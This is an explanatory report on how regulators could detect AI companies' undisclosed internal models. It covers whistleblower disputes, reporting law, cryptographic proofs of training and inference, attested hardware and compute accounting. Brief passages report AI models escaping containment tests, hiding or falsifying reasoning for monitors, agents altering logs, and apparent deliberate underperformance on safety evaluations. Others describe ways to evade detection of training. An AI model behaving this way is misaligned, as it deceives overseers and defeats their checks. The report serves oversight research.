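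OpenAI's statement and Korbak's account could both be true, since the company may have objected to how Korbak passed information to METR and not to the concerns themselves. Even then, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators, especially since, according to the letter, OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation "in real time". That would seriously hamper an evaluator who depends on interviews, as METR did at Anthropic, because staff often know which records to ask for.

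The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or restrict METR's work. METR still published its test of OpenAI's monitoring system on October 22, although it may have done much of the work before the dismissals.

A week later 20 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by November 13. They wanted to know what the three researchers had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. According to Constantin, the lawmakers called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers". The researchers defend themselves somewhat differently, saying they were doing their jobs by the rules of the time.

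### How far to rely on anonymous accounts

Employees who fear dismissal can speak anonymously. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on November 24, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the unreleased models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models.

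With 24 sources, it is very unlikely that the reporter or a single disgruntled employee invented the debate. But if the sources had all read the same internal memo, their accounts would amount to only one piece of evidence about the model. The article does not say how many of them had run the tests themselves. Worried employees are also more likely to call a reporter than satisfied ones, so the article can't show what share of the staff agrees with them.

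Some of its claims are better supported than others. The claim that the companies have stronger unreleased models is well supported, because both have announced results from such models, including Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Neither company denied having them in the replies Mills quotes. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

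The claim about control is harder to assess because the article gives no model, test or failure rate. "Difficult to contain" could mean that a model escaped once in a thousand attempts or in most of them. The sources also say that some models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for monitors. This serious allegation fits the public concern about Astra, but a regulator would need the transcripts to judge it.

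Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* made a similar complaint about a 2024 open letter in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave few details of the dangers they described. The signatories said confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. When employees leave out details to protect themselves, their claims are harder to check.

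A regulator can still use a vague account to decide what to ask for. After the Axios article, for example, a regulator could ask each company for a list of its internal models, the results of every containment test since the summer, and the records of any decision not to release a model. An anonymous tip is most useful when it includes a model's internal name, a date or the title of a document, because officials can then demand the evidence without relying on the sender.

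### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees' contracts can also keep them quiet. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for some were worth millions of dollars. The agreement also barred those who signed from mentioning that it existed.

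Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. The company dropped the terms and released former employees from them. In June it pointed out that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

That summer, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from going to regulators. Senator Chuck Grassley then asked OpenAI for records of its changes to the agreements, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. His letter also cited a report that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of its GPT-4o model, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). OpenAI denied cutting corners.

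That April, the company had also dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks (The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a harmless brainstorming document sent to three outside researchers. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he had earlier received an official warning for sharing a memo about weak security with OpenAI's board.

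### Whom an employee may tell, and about what

Several laws protect employees who report a problem, but each protects only certain people, for reports on certain subjects to certain recipients. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Grassley introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support, is still a proposal. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

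| | Who is protected | Whom they may tell | About what | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | The attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A lawsuit, with early court orders and legal fees |
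| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate | A breach of any law or regulation | A lawsuit for damages, and a penalty of up to $10,000 |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, shareholders and former staff | The company, the authorities and, in some cases, the public | A breach of the AI Act | National courts, where the employer must justify the dismissal |
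| Proposed federal act | Employees and contractors | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a manager | A security lapse, a breach of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | A Labor Department complaint, then federal court; reinstatement and double back pay |

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco who runs training clusters learns that their employer left its strongest model out of its confidential summary to the state. SB 53's protection probably doesn't apply, because managing safety risks is not the engineer's job. The general whistleblower law applies if the engineer reasonably believes the omission is illegal and tells a government agency or a manager. But SB 53 doesn't require a list of models, so the engineer would have to believe the omission made the summary materially misleading.

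If the company then dismissed the engineer, the engineer could sue and would have to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company would then have to show by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway. This favors the employee, although a case can take years.

Neither California law protects an employee for disclosing information to METR, Redwood or a journalist, so the dismissed OpenAI researchers could not rely on these laws for their conversations with outside evaluators. They might have a case if they could show that concerns they raised with managers contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would answer that it dismissed them for breaking its information policies, and a court could make the company produce the evidence it has not published.

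SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and brief directors every quarter. These requirements could help an employee whose manager is ignoring a problem, but they do less when the directors already know about it and have decided to accept it.

In November 2025, Europe's AI Office opened an encrypted channel through which people can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. The EU's protection against retaliation has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. An employee needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that the law covers it. This standard helps employees report on models kept in-house, because lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to those models. An employee can also go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger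 is imminent. But an employee in San Francisco would have trouble getting a European court to reverse their dismissal.

Federal law already protects some employees who disclose trade secrets or report securities fraud. An employee who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected crime or other breach of law, can't be held liable for it under trade-secret law. Since Anthropic went public in November, its staff have also had the protections for employees of listed companies who report securities fraud. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. A false claim about an internal model could qualify if the company made it to investors, but probably not if it made the claim only to California's emergency office.

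The largest gap in whistleblower protection is for employees who report dangers that involve no illegal activity. The 2024 open letter, reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, objected that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal activity, while many AI risks are not yet regulated. SB 53 partly closes this gap for a few employees, and the federal bill would close more of it. Neither would clearly protect someone who revealed only that a company had a stronger model than it admitted, if the model posed no specific danger and the company had broken no law.

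### Why employees may stay silent or get it wrong

A company can limit what each employee knows. One team might train a model, another test it and a third use it under a code name, so that no team could tell whether a report to the state was complete. Companies have good security reasons to divide information this way, but doing so also leaves fewer potential witnesses.

If 200 people know about an undeclared model and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one reports it is 98% (1 − 0.98<sup>200</sup>). If only 10 people know, the chance falls to 18%. If a colleague's dismissal then halves each person's chance of reporting, it falls to about 10%. Real employees influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but a secret is much less likely to get out when only a small team knows it. An anonymous reporter is also easier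 to identify when only 10 people could have written the report.

Being paid in shares also discourages employees from reporting. An employee with $5 million in company shares would lose $500,000 if their report cut the price by 10%, and if dismissed could also lose any shares they had not yet earned. Going public helps a little, because employees can then sell their earned shares on the open market instead of waiting for the company to arrange a sale.

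Honest employees can also be mistaken, as some of Anthropic's staff were about Claude Mythos Preview's research contributions. An employee who opposes further training may pick out the most alarming test results, while one who owns many shares in the company may exaggerate the model's abilities. Officials need to ask for all the results, including those the employee did not send.

Some leaks do damage. Details of the design that made Astra's reasoning less visible could matter a great deal to a regulator, but they could also help OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in finding out who revealed them, even if the public was better off knowing. An employee could avoid this conflict by reporting the details in confidence to a government agency, provided the agency had staff who understood them and the law protected such reports.

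As AI does more of the work, fewer people will see how a company builds and uses its models. A project that once needed 200 researchers may need 10, with AI agents writing the code and running the experiments. Investigators could read the agents' logs instead of interviewing staff, but logs are less reliable if the agents can alter them, as OpenAI's agents did during the Hugging Face attack.

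## Proof-of-learning and cryptographic evidence about training runs

A company can make its logs much harder to alter by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each log as soon as it writes it. Cryptographers have built more ambitious tools on the same idea, and some let a company prove facts about a model without revealing it. This is attractive for unreleased models because companies usually refuse access to protect their secrets. But most of these tools are prototypes, and they can prove only which computation ran, so finding out what a model can do still requires testing it.

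### Commitments, proofs and trusted chips

The fingerprint is a hash, like the ones Anthropic and OpenAI could have published with their December statement. Changing a single character of a file changes its hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A company that publishes the hash of a model's weights has committed itself to those weights and can't later pass off another snapshot as the same model. But a hash doesn't show whether a file's contents are true, so a company can just as easily commit to a false log.

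To commit to many records at once, a company hashes each record, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. For a million records, that takes 20 rounds. The company can later reveal a single record with 20 hashes, and an inspector can confirm the record was in the original collection without seeing any of the others.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ana wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. The friend holds them behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, and asks Ana which happened. If the balls were the same colour, Ana would have about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the friend is convinced but still doesn't know which ball is which colour. Modern versions can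 prove that a whole computer program was run correctly. A company runs the program on secret inputs, commits to the intermediate results and produces a proof file, and random checks on that file would almost certainly expose a wrong result.

Trusted hardware relies on the chip's maker rather than on a mathematical proof. The maker puts a secret key inside each chip. When the machine starts, the hardware hashes the code it loads and signs the hash with the key, producing a signed statement called an attestation. Intel, AMD and Nvidia all sell chips with this feature, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026). A customer can compare the hash in the attestation with the hash of published source code before sending any data. This takes far less computing than a proof, but it fails if the maker is dishonest or somebody extracts the key.

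### How proof-of-learning works

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed the best-known scheme for proving that a training run took place. They designed it to settle disputes over stolen models and to check work done on other people's computers.

Training consists of a long series of steps. In each step, the program takes a batch of data, works out how to adjust the weights so that the model does better on that batch, and changes them slightly. Under proof-of-learning, the trainer keeps a log of:

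- the weights, saved at regular intervals
- which data went into each step, in order, with a hash of that data
- the settings, such as how large a change each step may make

The trainer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, then signs it and publishes it with a date. The verifier loads a saved snapshot, repeats the training steps that follow it using the logged data and settings, and compares the result with the next snapshot. If the two are close enough, the verifier accepts that stretch of training.

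The verifier also checks where the training started. A new model has random weights with a known statistical pattern, which training quickly disturbs. In the experiments, a statistical test could detect training after an average of seven steps for one network and a single step for another. If a trainer started from an existing model, it has to supply a proof for that model too, and so on back to a random start. This would be useful to a regulator, because companies often build new internal models by continuing to train old ones.

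The verifier can repeat only some of the training steps. Jia and colleagues check the largest changes to the model in each pass through the data, but random checks give a simpler guarantee. If 1% of the steps are false, 300 random checks will find at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.95). The trainer must publish its commitment before the verifier chooses which steps to check. Otherwise, the trainer could make only those steps true.

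Random checks are much less likely to find false steps when there are only a few. If 100 steps in a million are false, 300 checks have a 3% chance of finding one, and the verifier would need about 30,000 checks for a 95% chance. A short final stage of training can greatly change a model's behaviour, so the verifier should probably repeat all of that stage and sample the rest.

The cost of checking depends on how often the company saves the weights. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, using about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Suppose a run of that size has a million steps. Repeating 300 of them would take about 8,000 chip-hours on H100s, or $16,000 at $2 an hour. But the company would have to store a million snapshots of 810 gigabytes each to let inspectors check any single step. Saving only every hundredth step would reduce storage to a manageable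 8.1 petabytes, but each check would then cover 100 steps, and 300 checks would cost about $1.6 million.

A regulator would also be using proof-of-learning for a purpose it was not designed for. Jia and colleagues worry about someone who claims training they did not do, and they define cheating as producing a proof with fewer resources than the training would take. A company with a secret model has done more training than it admits. It could give a regulator a valid proof for its declared model and not mention the secret one.

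### Why a rerun doesn't match exactly

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the answer. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A chip used for AI adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run, and different types of chip divide up the work differently. Each error is tiny, but the errors can grow because later steps build on earlier ones.

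Jia and colleagues repeated the entire training of ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, from the same starting weights and with the same data in the same order. The resulting model was about 96% as far from the original as a separately trained model would have been. When they restarted from the saved weights at each step, the error was about 0.1% of that distance.

The verifier therefore has to accept results within a tolerance, which must be larger than the noise in an honest rerun and smaller than the difference between unrelated models. Saving the weights once per pass through the data was enough to leave a wide gap between these bounds. However, the check can't detect a change smaller than the tolerance. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) also reports that forged proofs have passed verification.

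Developers can remove much of the noise by forcing chips to add numbers in a fixed order. In the 2021 experiments, this slowed training, lowered ResNet-20's accuracy by more than one percentage point and still left over half the error. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that more recent software gave exact repeatability on a model with 7 billion parameters running on eight H100s, and reduced speed by 1.6% to 8.2%. One common way of dividing a larger model among chips remains a problem, because the available fix reduces the data transfer speed between them by 64% to 89%.

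Exact repeatability would also allow referee protocols. Two parties run the same computation and commit to every intermediate result. If their final answers differ, a referee compares their results at the midpoint to see whether they had already diverged, then keeps halving the stretch that contains the first disagreement. For a run of a million steps, about 20 comparisons are enough to find the first step where they disagree, and the referee repeats only that step to see who was wrong. The method requires at least one honest party, and somebody has to pay for a second complete run. Anyone is unlikely to pay for a second $100 million training run, but a regulator might pay to repeat a safety test that costs a few hundred dollars.

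### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Anyone who checks a proof-of-learning log sees the model's weights and some of its training data, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid exposing them, but training is much harder to prove than ordinary use of a model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is long, often random and orders of magnitude more complex than ordinary use, and that each step depends on the ones before it. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), most early proofs covered only simple models such as decision trees.

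Researchers have made more progress with a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it leaves the main model fixed and trains a small add-on called an adapter. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), proving one step took about 17 or 31 seconds, depending on the adapter's size, and a laptop could check the proof in under 8 milliseconds. At the faster speed, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 47 hours. Another system, VeriLoRA, took about 250 seconds to prove each step of this kind on a model with 13 billion parameters.

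*zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times for training models of up to 13 billion parameters. These times are partly calculated, because the researchers timed the individual operations on synthetic data and added up the results for each model's dimensions. This is a reasonable way to estimate proving time, but it doesn't show that the whole system would work on a real training run of that size.

These methods are far from able to prove a complete training run of a leading model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote an estimate that the proof would take about 500,000 times as much computing as the training. At that ratio, proving a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion. The proofs also use exact arithmetic, while AI chips round, so a proof would certify a slightly different computation from the one that took place.

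In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed avoiding most of this overhead by combining proofs with spot checks. The company would commit to the model's design, data and starting weights before training, and then to selected intermediate results at every step. An auditor would attach its own device to the network cables between servers and hash the traffic. Without these independent hashes, a company could commit to consistent records of a computation that never happened. The auditor would then choose steps at random, and the company would repeat them and prove in zero knowledge that the results matched both its commitments and the traffic.

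They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, and that a deployable proof of concept is about three years away. The estimate depends on solving 13 open problems. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, and models that use only some of their weights for each token. Companies now rely heavily on these techniques to build their best models, so a first version might be unable to check the models that regulators care about most.

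Some proofs cover narrower claims, such as claims about training data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, in which a company commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can later request a calculation on them and receive only the result and a proof that it is correct. For example, a company that says it removed a list of 5,000 virology papers before training could prove that none of them was in the committed data, without revealing that data. But the model might still have learned the same biology from other sources, so the auditor would have to test the model for that knowledge.

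### Proving which model answered

Proofs of inference (running a finished model) have improved quickly. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described zero-knowledge proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference, citing work from 2024. On November 2, Anthropic released FlashProve, which it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a provider commits to a model and then proves that this model produced each response.

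*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports FlashProve's performance on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. One H100 can prove about 110 tokens per second. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. Proving an answer takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as producing it.

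That may be affordable for a safety test. In the British institute's simulated network attack, each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. At FlashProve's speed, proving an attempt that used all of them would take 10.5 days on a single H100 and cost about $500. The actual cost would be higher, because a leading model is probably larger than Llama 4 Maverick and a long attack involves much longer requests.

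Proving that every answer a company's staff receive came from the declared model would take too much chip time, but inspectors could ask for proofs of a random sample. Proving one request in a thousand would add about 7% to the company's chip time. If staff made a million requests and an undeclared model secretly produced 1% of the answers, a thousand random proofs would almost certainly expose this. But inspectors could sample only the requests they knew about, so a company could hide the undeclared model on a separate system.

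Anthropic is one of the companies that regulators would want to check, so it helps that outsiders can examine FlashProve. Its code is public, and the team used Lean to prove that the protocol is sound, meaning that a false claim has almost no chance of passing. Pogorelec notes that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. Somebody else would have to confirm that they match before a regulator relied on FlashProve.

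The company Attestable has published early results for Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model from Google. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Attestable's proofs take less than a second to check, but that the company has not named its proof system or published its total proving time. A fair comparison with FlashProve is therefore not yet possible.

A tester who holds a copy of the weights can use a method that needs much less computation. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes taking a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations while it answers, which the tester can compare with one from its own copy. The method tolerates differences between chips, and in the paper's tests it detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. It would suit the European AI Office better than an evaluator such as METR,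 because the Office can demand a model's weights and such evaluators usually can't.

| Method | What it proves | Reported or estimated cost | Largest model tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Selected stretches of training lead from one saved snapshot to the next | Storage, plus repeating the selected steps | ResNet-50, with roughly 25 million parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proof of adapter fine-tuning (VeriLoRA) | A step of fine-tuning was correct | About 250 seconds per step | 13 billion parameters |
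| Zero-knowledge proof of full training | Every step was correct | About 500,000 times the cost of training a leading model | Tens of millions of parameters |
| Spot checks with network monitoring | Random steps match the company's commitments and the network traffic | 2% to 10% of the cost of training | None, since nobody has built the full system |
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference (FlashProve) | A committed model wrote a particular answer | 72 to 94 times the cost of the answer | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active |
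| Attested hardware | A machine loaded particular code | Little extra computing | Models in commercial use |

Attested hardware is the only method in the table that customers already use, but its security has limits. In a recent test, the researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, then disconnected three providers, one of which apparently ran only on attested hardware, according to Miller. Three providers are too few to support a general conclusion, but attestation doesn't cover resellers or apps that a prompt may pass through on its way to the protected machine.

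Attesting a large training run is also harder than attesting a chatbot, because thousands of chips have to authenticate one another. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) report in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that, as of April 2025, the secure mode on AI chips did not support jobs that used several chips at once. They propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that records what the chip does. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its keys. Many such devices could combine their records to prove that a model was trained with less than a certain amount of compute, without revealing the exact figure.

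In principle, the devices could prove that nobody had ever used them to train a model above a certain size. No other hardware proposal comes as close to verifying a negative claim, but the proof would cover only chips that had the device. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think custom verification hardware would take six to ten years to reach regulators, which is a long time given how fast AI is advancing.

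### Compute accounting

Inspectors can look for a company's undeclared models through compute accounting, which means matching all of the company's chip time to declared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that this can rule out a large secret project only in the clusters the inspectors cover.

The inspectors have to account for nearly all of the chip time. If they can't explain 5% of it at a company with 100,000 H100s, a single quarter already leaves room for a large undeclared model. Over a whole year, at 40% utilisation, those 5,000 chips could do:

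5,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 31,536,000 ≈ 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

That is over one and a half times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B and six times the European threshold for systemic risk. To rule out a hidden run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the inspectors would have to account for more than 99.2% of the chip time. For a company with a million chips, they would have to account for more than 99.9%.

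Even a very small unexplained share of compute could be enough to improve an existing model. Distilling a strong model into a small one can take as little as 1.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, the estimate for DeepSeek's small model, and the same 5,000 chips could do that in under 13 minutes. Compute accounting is therefore better at showing that a company has not trained a large new model from scratch than at showing that it has no improved version of a declared one.

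Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, says inspectors have to confirm that the chips they can see did the declared work and that the company isn't using other chips they can't see. Records such as invoices and electricity bills would help with hidden chips, and officials could have demanded these records under Biden's order.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a system for logging jobs on the chips that inspectors can see. A company would record each job's chip-hours, chip type, time, and owner or account. For research jobs, it would also log the code and data, and for inference jobs, the model, the number of tokens and whether the output was used in training. It would then sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify.

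The question about training matters because inference can be part of training. During reinforcement learning, most of the chips may be generating the model's attempts at tasks at any given moment. An inspector who knew only that a cluster was running a declared model would not know whether the model's outputs would later be used to train an undeclared one.

The company would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it says do not make its models more capable, chosen in proportion to the computing they use. If the company mislabelled one project that used 5% of this computing, the sample would have a 79% chance of including it, rising to 95% over two reports. The company would write the description, so spotting the false label would then depend on whether the auditor could see the project's code.

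Dean and Larsen do not think their basic system would withstand a company determined to cheat, but they argue that stronger auditing could keep its error to about 6%. For the company with 100,000 chips, 6% of a year's computing is about 7.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. With that error, the system would be accurate enough to check a company's promise to cut research from two-thirds of its computing to a fifth, but not a claim that the company has no undeclared model.

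Some of the gap has innocent explanations. In one of the example disclosures, 7% of the chips are idle because they are spares, broken or newly installed. Chips also repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a company that reports a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations when its chips did 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. An inspector could not tell from the totals alone whether the extra 0.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations were repeated work or a second project.

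Physical measurements can help, because a company can't edit them as easily as its own logs. When thousands of chips train one model, they calculate and exchange results in step, so the data centre's power use rises and falls rhythmically. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method for detecting this rhythm with a meter that takes two readings a second. In simulations where the operator did not try to hide training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs in a data centre that claimed to be doing only inference, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

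They also tried eight ways of hiding a run, and only one fooled the detector. In its strongest form, this method hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small-scale trials, training an equally good model while hiding it this way took about two to four times as much computing. These results are encouraging, but they need repeating in a real data centre. The detector would be most useful for clusters that supposedly only serve customers, because the rhythm would be there anyway in a cluster where the company openly trains models.

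*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares the electric current that a single chip draws with a recording of the work its owner declared. The check can fail without warning if the recording is corrupt, so inspectors would have to make the recording themselves or watch the owner make it.

Companies may resist even a simple version of compute accounting, as Anthropic did when it withdrew METR's planned check of how it allocated its computing. Dean and Larsen suggest first putting the disclosures in the frameworks that large developers publish under California's SB 53, which would make a company liable for breaking its own commitments. They want to move the disclosures as soon as possible to financial reports or another channel with stronger penalties.

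### Testing a committed model

A regulator could not determine from even a perfect record of a training run whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, so someone still has to test the model. Cryptography can make the test result more trustworthy by tying it to a particular model.

An attested evaluation would work roughly as follows:

1. The company publishes the hash of the model's weights.
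2. The evaluator then chooses the test questions, so that the company cannot have prepared that snapshot for them.
3. The model answers on attested hardware, or the company supplies a proof of inference for each answer.
4. The evaluator confirms that every answer came from the committed weights, and grades them.
5. Inspectors later ask for proofs of randomly chosen requests from the company's staff, to confirm that they use the same model.

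This would prevent a company from giving testers a weaker snapshot than the one its staff use. Pogorelec points out that an outside evaluator can't currently confirm that the model it tested is the one in use. The fifth step would be especially valuable for an unreleased model, which has no public version to compare it with.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a related proof that a committed snapshot reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chooses. The computation this proof requires doesn't depend on how long training took, so a company could use it even when proving the full training run would take far too much computation.

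Attested hardware would probably be more practical than a proof of inference for tests with secret questions. To produce a proof, the company has to process the questions itself, so it could read them. On attested hardware, the questions can stay encrypted until they reach code that both sides have inspected, which hides the questions from the company and the weights from the evaluator.

Attesting an evaluation would not fix weaknesses in the test. With poor elicitation or deliberate underperformance, the right model would produce a genuine score that understated its ability. A proof of inference would have certified both GPT-6 Astra's lower score on safety research and its higher score on capabilities research. Petrie and colleagues describe making tests reliable when a developer may have trained the model to do badly as a very difficult open problem. Their devices might show that no such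 training took place, but the researchers think this would be hard without revealing private details.

Models also change often. A company that fine-tunes an internal model every day gets a new hash every day, and the hash doesn't show whether the change was trivial or dangerous. A regulator would need a rule for when to repeat the test, perhaps based on how much the company has trained the model since the last test.

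Proofs of inference could also support claims that a model is strong. A company that says its model found a mathematical proof could show that the committed model wrote the key steps in response to particular prompts. Publishing the prompts would let readers judge how much a person had helped. If the company had also committed to a complete log of its requests beforehand, it could show how many attempts had failed.

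### What is available today

Several smaller providers, including Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, already sell inference on attested hardware. OpenAI said in November that it was testing something similar, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published papers on the subject. These services exist to protect customers' prompts, but the same attestations could help an evaluator.

FlashProve is a working prototype that anyone can download, and Attestable describes its results as an early version. Proof-of-learning and zero-knowledge proofs of training remain research projects, and nobody has demonstrated either on a complete training run of a leading model. The tamper-proof devices and the published schemes for full compute accounting are still proposals.

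*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David [in Somerville], 2026), a summary by a self-described non-expert, concludes that verification tools are not ready to deploy. If governments agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres operate again under the agreement.

Researchers disagree about which checks to build first. Some want to start by verifying that chips are used only to run approved models, because this is easier than checking training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the effort there, since checks on training would allow some training to continue. When there is no pause, a regulator needs checks on training because the companies it oversees train models constantly.

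Hash commitments are ready now and cost almost nothing. An ordinary server can hash an 810-gigabyte model in less than an hour. New York's new office has the power to add reporting duties, and could use it to require companies to submit, with each quarterly summary, a hash of every snapshot their staff use widely. If an employee or a later investigation revealed a model whose hash the company had not submitted, officials would have proof of the omission.

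## Estimating undisclosed capabilities from outside

A regulator can't get a hash or a proof without the company's cooperation, but outsiders can estimate some things from the company's published figures, satellite images of its data centres, its financial filings and the models it has already released. These estimates are inexpensive to make, and several have turned out to be accurate. They are much more informative about a company's resources than about what any one of its models can do.

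### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models going back to GPT-3.5, including one internal model. AI companies usually keep this measurement secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reported the figures, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use loss as a shared measure of progress. He acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

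Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example of the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester shows the model the first three words and looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token in a long text, takes the natural logarithm of each probability, averages the results and reverses the sign:

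loss = −(ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>) / N

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. At 60%, the loss would be 0.51, so a lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is the same measurement on another scale (*e* raised to the power of the loss).

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR. They fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, which fell in February 2026. The loss dropped by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that OpenAI's best model assigned to the correct token grew by about 2% a year before the breakpoint and about 17% a year after it. They left the internal model out of the fit, so the result does not depend on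 it. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend.

The ratio is high partly because progress in the earlier period was slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although they were released almost three years apart. If the loss had been falling by 0.04 a year instead of 0.022, recent progress would be about four times as fast as in the earlier period.

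One explanation for the change is that OpenAI was catching up. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, OpenAI sped up by fixing its problems, applying a backlog of ideas and using chips it already had. gw thinks METR should have included this explanation. That seems right, because the faster pace might not outlast the backlog, but could continue if AI's help with research caused it. Less than a year of data is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

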